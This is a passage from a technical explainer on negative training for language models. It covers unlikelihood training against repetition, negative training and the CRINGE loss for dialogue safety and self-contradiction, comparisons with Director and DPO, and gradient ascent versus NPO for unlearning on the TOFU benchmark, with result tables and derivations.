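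The sequence-level objective addresses the second flaw by training on the model's own text. The current model receives 50 words of an article and greedily generates the next 100. The unlikelihood loss then penalizes each word that is part of a sequence that has already occurred. Welleck and colleagues used this objective to fine-tune finished models for 1,500 updates, compared with up to 150,000 in the original training. For each update, they randomly chose the sequence-level penalty or the original training loss with equal probability.

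### Results on Wikipedia text

The main experiment used a 16-layer Transformer trained on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles totaling more than 100 million words. The table gives the share of duplicate four-word sequences in the continuations, along with perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts human text. A perplexity of 25 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely words.

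| Training | Repetition, greedy search | Repetition, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | .442 | .523 | 25.64 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | .283 | .336 | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level fine-tuning of the likelihood model | .137 | .019 | 25.42 |
| Both objectives | .058 | .013 | 26.72 |
| Human text | .006 | .006 | – |

Together the two objectives removed 87 percent of the repetition under greedy search and 98 percent under beam search, while perplexity rose by about 4 percent. Most of the improvement came from the short fine-tuning stage, but that stage hardly changed the model's predictions on human text. When Welleck and colleagues applied it to the likelihood model, the share of top predictions that repeated a recent word fell only from .627 to .609. Fine-tuning seems to have changed mainly what the model did once it had begun to repeat itself.

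Crowdworkers preferred text from the model trained with both objectives to text from the likelihood-only model in 41 of 50 comparisons, with beam search used for both. They also chose it more often than two established remedies, nucleus sampling (47 to 33) and beam blocking (50 to 34), but neither result was statistically significant. A smaller group of language researchers preferred it more clearly, by 30 to 6 over nucleus sampling and 25 to 9 over beam blocking. Crowdworkers still preferred human-written continuations to the model's, 46 to 26.

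The gain also depends on the decoding method. With nucleus sampling at $p = 0.9$, the likelihood-only model had a repetition score of .015, so there was little repetition for unlikelihood training to remove.

The fine-tuning stage also reduced repetition in OpenAI's GPT-2, from .506 to .042 under greedy search. Welleck and colleagues say the model maintained its quality, since its perplexity on Wikipedia text improved from 20.75 to 18.49. But half of the updates trained the model on Wikipedia text, which would lower perplexity anyway. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same articles lowered perplexity to 15.82, though repetition was still .460. The model trained with penalties was therefore noticeably worse at predicting text than the one given ordinary fine-tuning.

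### Why the penalties did not ruin the model

In the fine-tuning stage, the current model generated the negatives by greedy search, so each penalized word was the most probable word at its position. The same was true of A in the four-token example, where the first penalty spread probability instead of squeezing it.

The token-level negatives are earlier words in the training sequence, not words the model chose. A position late in a 1,536-word sequence can have hundreds of them, nearly all very improbable. The unlikelihood gradient shrinks as a word's probability falls, so the loss acts mainly on the few earlier words that the model was at risk of repeating.

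Repetition is also unusually well suited to penalties, because the model's second choice is often a good word. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FOCUS & RePAIR* on a Llama model without any training. They found where each loop began, replaced its first two tokens with alternatives from the model's top two candidates, and let the model continue. The share of repetitive outputs fell from 26.6 to 10.8 percent under greedy search and from 5.9 to 0.7 percent under nucleus sampling. Ruling out the first choice is often enough to get a sensible continuation, which isn't true for harmful requests or private facts.

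Accurate labels also mattered. In a side experiment, Welleck and colleagues penalized words chosen at random from the model's continuations. Penalizing a random 10 percent reduced greedy repetition on the validation articles from .429 to .253, perhaps because the text was so repetitive that many of the penalties fell on repeated words. Penalizing 90 percent left greedy repetition at .434 and halved the number of different words in the continuations. Penalizing the repeated sequences reduced repetition to .130.

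Even the run with 90 percent random penalties did not collapse. Its perplexity rose only from 24.6 to 26.5, most likely because half of its updates were still ordinary likelihood training. Every version of unlikelihood training in these experiments included some likelihood training, either inside the loss or in alternate updates, so we can't infer from them whether training on the unlikelihood loss alone would be stable.

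The balance between the two terms must be tuned. *Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses the loss to discourage chatbots from pasting reference text into their replies. It cites an earlier concern that too large a penalty weight $\alpha$ may lower the probability of the correct word late in training. Its version of the loss multiplies the penalty by $\cos((1-p)\pi) + 1$, where $p$ is the bad word's probability. This multiplier falls from two to zero as the word becomes less likely, so the penalty fades even faster than in the original loss.

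### A reward for not repeating

Unlikelihood training needs a person or a rule to identify the bad tokens. A fault such as toxicity may come with only a score for the whole text. Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021), in *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, therefore added reinforcement learning, though they tested it only on repetition. The model continued a batch of prefixes greedily, and each continuation received a reward of one minus its share of duplicate four-token sequences. The update made continuations with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. Training alternated between this update, the sequence-level unlikelihood loss and ordinary likelihood.

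With greedy decoding, the small GPT-2 model had a repetition score of .056 after unlikelihood training alone. Adding the reward lowered the score to between .005 and .009, depending on the settings, and perplexity was close to 19.3 with or without the reward. Training with the reward but not the unlikelihood loss gave a score of .032, so identifying the bad tokens still helped. Under nucleus sampling at $p = 0.9$, unlikelihood training gave nearly the same results with and without the reward.

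Lagutin and colleagues also tried PPO for the reinforcement learning, but perplexity became unstable during training. Rewarding tokens individually worked less well than giving one reward for the whole text. Despite its name, the method is not purely negative training, because it reinforces the better continuations.

### Was the likelihood objective really at fault?

Unlikelihood training reduced repetition, but that did not show what causes repetition, and other researchers soon proposed different causes. Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, attributed it to language itself, in which some words are likely to follow a great many others, so generation keeps returning to them. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) explained why loops last. It found that a single earlier occurrence of a sentence raised the probability of repeating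 it in more than 90 percent of cases, and further repeats strengthened the effect.

The most direct challenge came from Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*. They sorted training texts by how repetitive they were and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each portion. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, with over ten times as much repetition as their training data. The researchers then trained on complete datasets with the ordinary likelihood objective, but randomly hid repeated phrases from the model's attention to reduce its reliance on copying. The share of duplicate four-token sequences fell from 32.6 to 2.1 percent, compared with 22.9 percent for token-level unlikelihood. They conclude that the likelihood objective is a superficial explanation for repetition, and that penalties work because they stop the model from learning the repetition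 in its data.

That experiment shows that likelihood training does not have to produce loops, but its comparison of remedies is less fair to unlikelihood training. Hiding the repeats raised perplexity from 21.98 to 28.26, while token-level unlikelihood left it at 21.93. Li and colleagues also left out the sequence-level objective, which had produced most of the improvement in 2019.

Training data can't be the whole explanation either. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) compared model families trained on the same text collection, The Pile. Each model generated text by repeatedly choosing its top prediction, with only the last two tokens as context. Pythia models often ended up producing the same token forever, usually a line break. GPT-Neo models of similar size often reached the line break too, but seldom stayed on it. The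 comparison is observational, and two tokens of context are far from normal use, so the result doesn't refute the training experiments of Li and colleagues.

Research on reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, has partly returned the debate about repetition to likelihood training. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested open models on problems from a high school mathematics contest. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 percent of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the teacher model whose outputs it was trained on, looped in 4 percent. If the smaller model had learned its teacher's distribution perfectly, it would loop no more often than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues point to errors in learning as a key cause.

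Their simplest example shows how such errors can arise. Suppose the teacher takes the correct next step 70 percent of the time and goes back to the start 30 percent of the time. A student that can't tell the correct step from four others maximizes likelihood by giving each of the five a probability of 0.14. Going back still has a probability of 0.30, so greedy decoding chooses it every time. Much as in the first flaw that Welleck and colleagues described, the student has the best likelihood available to it and its top choice is still wrong. Here, though, a better learner trained on the same objective would not make the mistake.

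### Do current models still need it?

Ordinary chat models loop much less than GPT-2 did. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on requests paired with suitable responses, seems to help when the data contain little repetition. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama 2 on Alpaca, a set of such pairs, reduced the share of duplicate two-token sequences in its output from 48 to 15 percent. Fine-tuning it on instruction data built from Wikipedia articles raised the share to 54 percent.

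Loops still occur in some small open models, especially in structured output. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) found that prompts for prose produced loops in none of Qwen3-4B's responses and 7 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's. Prompts for structured text, such as lists and data records, produced loops in 21 percent of Qwen's responses and 16 percent of Llama's. Compressed models are also more vulnerable. When Lee and colleagues shrank a Llama model by removing parts of it, its repetition rate under greedy decoding rose from 27 to about 63 percent, even after fine-tuning. Qwen's documentation tells users to avoid greedy decoding in Qwen3's reasoning mode because it can cause endless repetition.

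Random sampling reduces the problem but doesn't always end a loop. Under top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9, a token with a probability of 0.9 or more is the only candidate left, and self-reinforcement can raise the probability of a loop's tokens that high. Chen and Wang therefore add a decoding penalty that grows exponentially with the number of times a continuation has already occurred. Combined with an existing penalty called DRY, it reduced the number of structured responses that looped until the length limit from 150 to zero out of 1,800. DRY itself lowered accuracy on mathematics tests by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points. The new penalty without DRY's length-based term kept the default accuracy and left one response at the limit. Many users can therefore stop loops by changing the decoding, without retraining the model.

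Lee and colleagues also object that unlikelihood training lowers the probability of earlier tokens without indicating what should replace them, and that it often worsens perplexity. One of their methods pairs each repetitive continuation with a good one that starts from the same point, so it does not learn from negative examples alone.

The loss has nevertheless come back into use for reasoning models. In *Learning When to Continue and When to Stop*, He, Yi and colleagues (2026) used a training method in which a model learns from a frozen copy of itself that can see the correct solution. Some of the resulting models repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens. To reduce this, the researchers collected loops that the original model had produced and applied the unlikelihood loss to part of the third occurrence of each repeated passage. On Qwen3-1.7B, the share of responses that hit the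 length limit fell from 7.55 to 2.92 percent, and average accuracy on three mathematics contests rose slightly, from 22.99 to 23.66 percent.

Accuracy rose much more, to 27.82 percent, when they also trained the model to match the frozen copy's decisions about when to stop. The share of responses at the limit was then 4.77 percent. Collecting the loops from a model that had already gone through self-teaching, instead of from the original, reduced that share to 3.50 percent and raised accuracy to 28.38 percent. Those loops were closer to the mistakes the model was making during training. As in 2019, the penalty was added to a loss that taught the model what to write.

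## Can a dialogue model learn what not to say?

A simple rule can detect repeated phrases, but not rudeness or contradictions of what the speaker said earlier. Penalizing rude or contradictory replies requires a list of bad replies or labels on real replies. *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (He and Glass, 2019) tried this on small chatbots built from recurrent networks, an architecture that Transformers have since replaced.

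They compiled 500 hostile sentences, such as "you are stupid", and searched for inputs that would make the chatbot produce each one. A sentence counted as a hit if some input made it at least as probable, per word, as the average human reply. Between 16 and 41 percent of the sentences were hits, depending on the dataset. Training then alternated gradient ascent on the hostile sentence with an ordinary likelihood step on real dialogue, because preliminary experiments had shown that the likelihood step was necessary. The updates for a sentence stopped once it was no longer a hit, which limited how far gradient ascent could go.

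On chats about the Ubuntu operating system, hits fell from 16.4 percent to zero. On a list of 500 similar sentences held out of training, they fell from 12.6 to 2 percent, and to zero when the training list also included 2,000 machine-made paraphrases. Perplexity rose from 59.5 to 62.1. The results were weaker on film subtitles, where hits on the held-out list fell from 36.6 to 6 percent even with the paraphrases.

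He and Glass used the same method against boring replies, penalizing any reply that made up too large a share of the model's recent output. On Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations, the most common reply fell from 37.4 percent of the output to 9.8 percent, close to the 10 percent in the human replies. Raters preferred the new replies in 36 percent of comparisons and the old ones in 18 percent. The new replies were more varied but not always more informative, and some were unrelated to the input.

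### One loss with four settings

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, turned the unlikelihood loss into a general tool for such faults:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_t \sum_{c \in C_t} \beta(c)\,\log\left(1 - \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

The trainer chooses the context $x$, the target text $y$, the candidate tokens $C_t$ to penalize at each position, and a weight $\beta(c)$ for each candidate. The target can be human text or the model's own output. The original repetition experiments set every weight to one. Both they and the dialogue experiments combined the penalty with a likelihood term.

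To reduce copying and repetition, Li and colleagues used the model's own replies as targets. A token became a candidate if it belonged to a phrase that had already appeared in the context (copying) or earlier in the same reply (repetition). They tested the method on ConvAI2 (small talk between people with assigned personas), Wizard of Wikipedia (conversations in which one speaker draws on encyclopedia passages) and ELI5 (long answers to questions). The table gives the share of phrases that were copied or repeated under greedy decoding.

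| Dataset | Penalty | Copied | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvAI2 | None | .113 | .021 |
| ConvAI2 | Both | .035 | .002 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | None | .441 | .014 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Copying only | .229 | .037 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Repetition only | .426 | .001 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Both | .313 | .009 |
| ELI5 | None | – | .617 |
| ELI5 | Repetition only | .015 | .055 |
| ELI5 | Both | .009 | .078 |

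The largest improvement was on ELI5, where the repetition penalty cut repetition from .617 to .055, compared with .010 in human answers. The F1 score, which measures word overlap with a human reply, rose from .130 to .183, and human judges preferred the new answers. On Wizard of Wikipedia, penalizing copying alone more than doubled repetition. Some of the probability taken from copied phrases seems to have gone to repeated ones, which the penalty did not cover. Penalizing copying did not have this effect on ConvAI2.

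A third version corrected the model's vocabulary. Chatbots overuse common words, so Li and colleagues weighted each penalty by how far the model's use of a word exceeded its use by humans:

$$\beta(c) = p_{\text{model}}(c)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{model}}(c)}{p_{\text{human}}(c)}$$

The most frequent of four word classes made up 40 percent of human usage. Its share of the model's output fell from 49.1 percent before the correction to 39.9 percent under the strongest penalty, but perplexity rose from 11.4 to 14.4 and F1 fell from .199 to .174. The next class rose from 28.2 to 33.9 percent, above the human figure of 30, while the rarest words rose only from 6.8 to 7.3 percent, still well below the human figure of 10. The softmax derivation would suggest this result, since penalizing the most likely words mainly raises the probability of the next most likely ones.

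### Teaching a chatbot not to contradict itself

The contradiction experiment used Dialogue NLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, is neutral toward it or contradicts it. Crowdworkers had labeled the sentences with simple facts about the speaker, and the dataset's creators derived the relations from those labels. Li and colleagues trained with ordinary likelihood on the consistent pairs and applied the unlikelihood loss to every token of the second sentence in about 110,000 contradictory pairs.

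They ran one experiment on isolated sentence pairs and another on full conversations, in which the bad sentence contradicted the speaker's persona or an earlier remark. In both they measured the perplexity of each kind of continuation and the selection accuracy, which is how often the model gave a consistent sentence a lower perplexity than a contradictory one. In the table, "Follows from shared facts" refers to pairs linked only by the fact labels, which are harder and noisier than pairs from the same conversation.

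| Measure | Pairs, before | Pairs, after | Conversations, before | Conversations, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity: follows, same conversation | 8.5 | 9.1 | – | – |
| Perplexity: follows from shared facts | 17.5 | 26.6 | 23.3 | 21.5 |
| Perplexity: neutral | 36.7 | 39.4 | 45.1 | 40.3 |
| Perplexity: contradictory | 12.5 | 248.9 | 35.9 | 63.5 |
| Perplexity: ordinary ConvAI2 dialogue | 11.4 | 11.9 | 11.4 | 11.8 |
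| Selection: follows, same conversation | 72% | 96% | – | – |
| Selection: follows from shared facts | 41% | 85% | 66.5% | 89.0% |
| Selection: neutral | 18% | 78% | 36.8% | 69.8% |

Before this training, the model predicted contradictions more easily than neutral sentences. Li and colleagues attribute this to shared wording, since a contradiction often repeats most of the sentence it contradicts. In one example, a speaker mentioned working in real estate for 12 years. The original model assigned a perplexity of 3.1 to a near-copy that changed the number to 15, and 3.9 to a correct paraphrase. After training, the perplexity of the contradiction rose to 17.6, while that of the paraphrase was almost unchanged at 3.8.

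Whether the model avoided a sentence also depended on what the speaker had said earlier. The perplexity of "I love running" rose from 25.5 to 226.9 when the speaker had said that they did not like running, and fell from 26.2 to 3.1 when they had said that they did.

The original model had not trained on Dialogue NLI, so the comparison mixes the effect of the penalties with that of the consistent examples. On isolated pairs, the penalties must account for the gain in selection accuracy, because the consistent sentences became slightly harder to predict. Only the contradictions became much less likely. In full conversations, the consistent sentences became more likely, and the rise for contradictions was much smaller. Li and colleagues measured only the probabilities of sentences they supplied, so the experiment doesn't show how often the trained model contradicted itself in its own replies.

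### Which word was the bad one?

In the real estate example, only the word "fifteen" is wrong, but the loss penalizes the whole sentence. This is the token-level credit problem, in which a label on an utterance does not identify the words that made it bad.

Tianxing He and James Glass found early on that frequent words in their list of hostile sentences lost probability even in ordinary text. They therefore exempted six common words and the marker that ends a sentence, so that in "i hate you" only "hate" was penalized. In the experiment on boring replies, the end marker appeared in every negative example, so the model became less likely to stop and wrote long, ungrammatical replies. Reducing the penalty on the marker to a tenth helped, but removing the penalty altogether made the replies extremely short.

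Neither the unlikelihood loss nor gradient ascent takes account of which word caused the contradiction, so the choice between them affects which harmless words are penalized most. The unlikelihood loss pushes hardest on likely tokens, while gradient ascent pushes hardest on unlikely ones. After "for fifteen", the word "years" is nearly certain, so the unlikelihood loss pushes much harder on "years" than on the surprising word "fifteen". Gradient ascent does the reverse, which suits this example, but in a bad sentence that contains a rare, harmless name, it would wrongly push hard on the name.

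Later tests found serious damage to fluency. Li, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Diversifying Neural Dialogue Generation via Negative Distillation*, retrained a Transformer chatbot once with the penalty on frequent replies and once with the vocabulary penalty. The model trained with the vocabulary penalty responded to a message about a phone turning itself off with fragments including "Birthday. Birthday." Human judges found the researchers' own method more fluent than either penalty in over 90 percent of comparisons. The researchers suggest that a stock phrase followed by nonsense escapes the penalty on frequent replies because it no longer counts as one. The comparison may overstate the harm from the vocabulary penalty, because they used the strongest setting from the 2019 experiments. Beam search with a length penalty reduced the damage from both training penalties.

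An obvious remedy is to label the bad words. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024), in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, point out that this need not take much more work, since an annotator who marks a text as offensive usually has to find the offensive part anyway. They penalized only the labeled tokens and trained on the rest with ordinary likelihood, but the output still deteriorated. With gradient ascent, repeated words became 17 times as common on one dataset and 38 times as common on another. With the unlikelihood loss, stray "??" marks appeared in 1.1 and 5.4 percent of outputs on the two datasets.

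A labeled bad utterance doesn't show the model which word belongs in place of a bad one. Welleck and colleagues didn't have this problem when they penalized repeated words in human text, because the next word of the text provided a correct answer at the same position.

### Borrowing an alternative from the model

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) objected in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* that the unlikelihood loss also promotes irrelevant tokens. Their loss compares each repeated token with the correct one and leaves the logits of all other tokens alone, but it works only where the correct token is known. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022) removed that requirement in *The Cringe Loss* by taking the alternative token from the model's own predictions. CRINGE stands for "ContRastive Iterative Negative GEneration".

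For each token of a bad utterance, the model first computes its logits from the preceding text. The method sets the bad token aside and keeps the $k$ highest-scoring tokens that remain, with $k$ equal to five in the experiments. It then draws one of these at random, in proportion to their probabilities, and treats it as the good token for that position. If $s^-$ is the logit of the bad token and $s^+$ that of the alternative, the loss is

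$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cr}} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,s^- - s^+}\right)$$

A training step lowers the bad token's logit by $\eta q$ and raises the alternative's by the same amount, where

$$q = \frac{p^-}{p^- + p^+}$$

is the bad token's share of the pair's combined probability. The push therefore fades once the bad token is much less likely than the alternative.

In the earlier four-token example, suppose A is bad and the method draws B. One step with $\eta = 1$ changes the probabilities of A, B, C and D from 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 to about 0.31, 0.53, 0.10 and 0.05. If D is bad and the method draws A, $q$ is only 0.08 and the probability of A rises to 0.62, compared with 0.71 under gradient ascent.

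The formula is the same as DPO's for a pair of single tokens, without the reference model and with $\beta$ equal to one. In effect, CRINGE compares each bad token with a preferred token supplied by the model. No person has to write or approve the alternative, but it is still positive information and only as good as the model. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a model that can already propose reasonable candidates. Because it usually draws likely tokens, it also reinforces tokens the model already ranks highly. That helps when the bad token was an isolated error, but not when the next most likely token is just as bad.

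CRINGE does not solve the credit problem either. It penalizes every word of a bad utterance, including the harmless ones, and, like the unlikelihood loss, it penalizes predictable words strongly.

Zhang and colleagues later proposed a different replacement. They take the original model's probabilities at the position of a bad token, set that token's probability to zero and rescale the others to add up to one. The model learns to match this distribution there and the original model's predictions at every other position. Removing D from the four-token example gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11, which keeps their proportions to one another the same. The method needs labels on individual tokens, but no examples marked as good. In their experiments, it reduced unwanted output and changed the model's other behavior less than the earlier losses did.

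### Results against unlikelihood and Director

*DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022), the main rival to CRINGE, also came from Meta AI. It adds a second output layer to a language model to estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, whether that token would lead to an acceptable utterance. During generation, the program multiplies each token's ordinary probability by this estimate and rescales the results. Negative examples train the second layer as a classifier, so the program can rule out a token without directly penalizing its ordinary probability. Human evaluators judged 107 of 150 DIRECTOR replies to toxic prompts safe, compared with 54 from the original model.

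Adolphs and colleagues compared the methods on three tasks. In the safety task, a chatbot with 400 million parameters answered toxic comments from Wikipedia discussions. In the second task, the same chatbot continued conversations in which it might contradict itself. A classifier judged the replies in both tasks. The third task used FITS, a set of about 22,000 conversations in which people had marked each of a chatbot's replies as good or bad. For this task, the researchers compared the output of a 2.7-billion-parameter model with human replies. All the methods trained on both positive and negative examples.

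| Method | Safe replies | Replies without contradiction | F1 on FITS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.4% | 79.3% | 14.9 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 92.3% | 17.5 |
| Director | 95.2% | 94.7% | 16.8 |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 95.3% | 17.8 |
| CRINGE, repeated | 99.9% | 96.5% | 17.8 |

In the repeated version, the trained model writes new replies to the original prompts, a classifier labels them good or bad, and training starts again with these examples added. The replies labeled bad are on-policy negatives, which reflect the mistakes the improved model still makes.

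The classifier that graded the replies had also labeled the new training examples, so the 99.9 percent safety score is weaker evidence than it seems. A separate test with the toxicity detector Perspective mostly supports the result. Perspective rated 99.9 percent of replies from repeated CRINGE as safe, compared with 97.5 percent after one round and 93.8 percent for unlikelihood, though Director reached 100 percent. Safe replies could be odd. For example, the CRINGE model responded to one obscene comment with sympathy and then asked, "Do you have any pets? I have a cat."

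The gains on open conversation were small. A version of Director that shared parameters between its two output layers scored 17.5, the same as unlikelihood. On topics absent from the training data, unlikelihood scored 18.5, one round of CRINGE 18.4 and repeated CRINGE 17.8. Adolphs and colleagues suggest that the lower score for repeated CRINGE may be a sign of overfitting.

### What thumbs-down could not teach

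Meta then used CRINGE on feedback from the public. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions to BlenderBot 3, a chatbot open to adults in the United States. They trained a reward model, partly on these reactions, to label the chatbot's other replies as good or bad. In tests on a 3-billion-parameter version, training only on the good replies raised the share of replies that the reward model labeled good from 83.3 to 90.3 percent. Adding the bad replies with the CRINGE loss raised that share only to 90.4 percent, but it raised F1 from 16.6 to 17.5.

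Their safety experiments separate the two kinds of information more clearly. The table shows the effect of adding different safety examples to the model trained on good and bad replies. "Hardest prompts" are the most hostile conversations, and "approved" refers to the reward model's rating of ordinary replies.

| Safety examples added | Safe on hardest prompts | Approved | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 90.4% | 17.5 |
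| Unsafe replies as negatives | 64.8% | 71.3% | 12.3 |
| Varied safe replies as positives | 99.4% | 87.7% | 15.6 |
| Varied safe replies as positives, and as negatives in harmless conversations | 99.6% | 90.4% | 17.2 |

Penalizing unsafe replies raised safety by five percentage points but considerably harmed ordinary conversation. Teaching the model to change the subject almost eliminated unsafe replies, but the model then changed the subject too often. Negative examples corrected this by penalizing evasive replies in harmless conversations. The penalty was enough in this case because the model could already produce better replies.

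### What preference training kept

These experiments belong to the period just before preference training became the usual way to shape chatbots, and their models were much weaker than current ones. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, connected the two approaches by adapting CRINGE to preference pairs. They multiplied the whole loss, including the likelihood term for the preferred response, by a gate:

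$$g = \sigma\left(\frac{b - \left[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right]}{\tau}\right)$$

The gate closes as the preferred response becomes much more likely than the rejected one. The value of $b$ determines the point at which it closes, and $\tau$ determines how gradually. DPO's gradient weakens in a similar way.

The researchers tested the methods on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers to user instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. All the methods used the same 10,000 human comparisons. The original CRINGE loss, with each preferred answer labeled good and each rejected one bad, had a win rate of 45.9 percent after one round. Keeping the answers paired raised it to 52.0 percent, and DPO scored 50.2. Good-or-bad labels omit the fact that a rejected answer was only worse than another answer to the same prompt.

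Repeating the training helped here too. A second round, using new answers ranked by a reward model, raised the paired version of CRINGE to 54.7 percent. The same procedure, which the researchers called Iterative DPO when applied to DPO, raised DPO to 53.6 percent.

DPO does not need the sampled alternative token, because each pair already contains a preferred response. Even in the paired version of CRINGE, the penalty on rejected tokens worked best with a weight of only 0.005 to 0.01 relative to the likelihood term. The method did not need a KL penalty to prevent degradation, probably because it still trained mostly by imitating good answers.

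## Why does gradient ascent destroy a model, and does a bounded loss prevent it?

Retraining a model without the text is the exact way to honor a deletion request, but it is too expensive to do every time. Gradient ascent is a cheaper method that runs the original training in reverse to try to undo its effect. It works for a few steps and then ruins the model, a failure that Zhang and colleagues, who introduced NPO, named catastrophic collapse.

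### A test with invented authors

A proper test of unlearning compares the model with one retrained without the forget set. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison practical by using invented facts, which no model could have learned in pretraining. GPT-4 generated 200 fictional authors and 20 questions and answers about each. The researchers fixed details such as birthplace and genre in advance to keep the authors varied. They fine-tuned a model on all 200, then tested methods for making it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them (1, 5 or 10 percent of the data). A second model, fine-tuned only on the remaining authors, is the standard for perfect forgetting.

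Model utility, one of TOFU's two main scores, is the harmonic mean of nine measurements, so a zero on any one makes the whole score zero. The measurements are the probability of the right answer, its word overlap with the model's own answer, and the model's preference for right answers over wrong ones, each taken on the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts.

Forget quality is based on the truth ratio:

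$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat a_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

Here $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the right answer to question $q$, the $\hat a_i$ are five wrong answers in the same format, and the exponents adjust for length. Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that compares the ratios from the unlearned model with those from the retrained one. A value near one means that the test found no difference, and Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. That threshold is easier to pass on the smallest task, because 40 questions about two authors give the test little data for detecting a difference.

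A model can also fail this test by forgetting too much. The retrained model still writes fluent but wrong answers about authors it wasn't trained on, so a model that produces gibberish doesn't resemble it.

### How the collapse unfolds

Zhang and colleagues ran gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B-chat. With two authors to forget, forget quality peaked at the sixth update and then fell sharply. With 10 or 20 authors, it never reached 0.05. Utility soon dropped to zero, the model's predictions moved far from those of the original model, and its answers turned into repeated words or gibberish. Adding a likelihood term on the retain set, known as a retain loss, did not prevent the decline. Stopping early would have helped, but the researchers found no pattern in when to stop.

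The loss, $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, has no lower bound. Reducing a response's probability from $10^{-200}$ to $10^{-201}$ lowers the loss as much as reducing it from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-3}$, although the first change has no practical effect. The step on the bad token's logit is also largest when the token's probability is close to zero. In a linear classifier, the weights for a forgotten class keep moving by nearly the whole input vector at every step. The parameters therefore drift in proportion to the number of steps, and in a language model the same parameters also produce all other text.

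Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, trace the problem to a factor in the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta p$$

The factor $1/p$ grows without limit as a token becomes less likely, so a small side effect on other text can become large. One study estimated this damage by taking the dot product of the unlearning gradient with the gradient of the loss on retained data. Over about 60 updates on the 10-author task, most of the damage occurred between steps 20 and 40, and it was at least as large as the forgetting. The early layers changed most. When the researchers limited how far the unlearning went, even plain gradient ascent caused more forgetting than damage.

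### A penalty that fades

NPO keeps the direction of gradient ascent but reduces the push on responses that have already lost probability. As before, let $r$ be the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The expression that remained after deleting DPO's preferred response, multiplied by $2/\beta$, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(-\beta \log r)\right] = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log(1 + r^\beta)\right]$$

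The reference model is frozen, so $\log r$ and $\log \pi_\theta$ have the same gradient. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

This is the gradient ascent update multiplied by the shrinking weight described earlier. The constant $\beta$ controls how soon the weight falls from one toward zero. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $r^\beta$ approaches one for every $r$, so the weight stays at one and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

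The table gives the weight for $\beta = 0.1$ and the number of updates each method would need to reach a given log-ratio if a full-strength update always lowered the log-ratio by one.

| Log-ratio | NPO weight | Updates, gradient ascent | Updates, NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −10 | 0.54 | 10 | 14 |
| −50 | 0.013 | 50 | about 760 |
| −100 | 0.00009 | 100 | about 110,000 |

The NPO loss can't fall below zero, but it reaches zero only if the response has a probability of exactly zero, which a softmax with finite logits never produces. No finite parameters minimize the loss, so training slows down but never reaches a point where it stops.

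### Linear and logarithmic drift

Zhang and colleagues proved a version of this for logistic regression, a model with two classes in which $\pi_\theta(y=1 \mid x) = \sigma(\langle x, \theta\rangle)$. It learns to forget $n$ examples by ordinary gradient descent with step size $\eta$. The theorem assumes that there are no more examples than input dimensions, that the inputs are linearly independent and of bounded length, and that they are nearly orthogonal, with inner products of at most a constant divided by $n$. Let $d_t$ be the total change in the examples' logits after $t$ steps, measured as the length of the vector of changes. Up to constants,

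$$d_t^{\text{GA}} \approx \frac{\eta\, t}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad d_t^{\text{NPO}} \approx \sqrt{n}\,\log\left(1 + \frac{\eta\, t}{n}\right)$$

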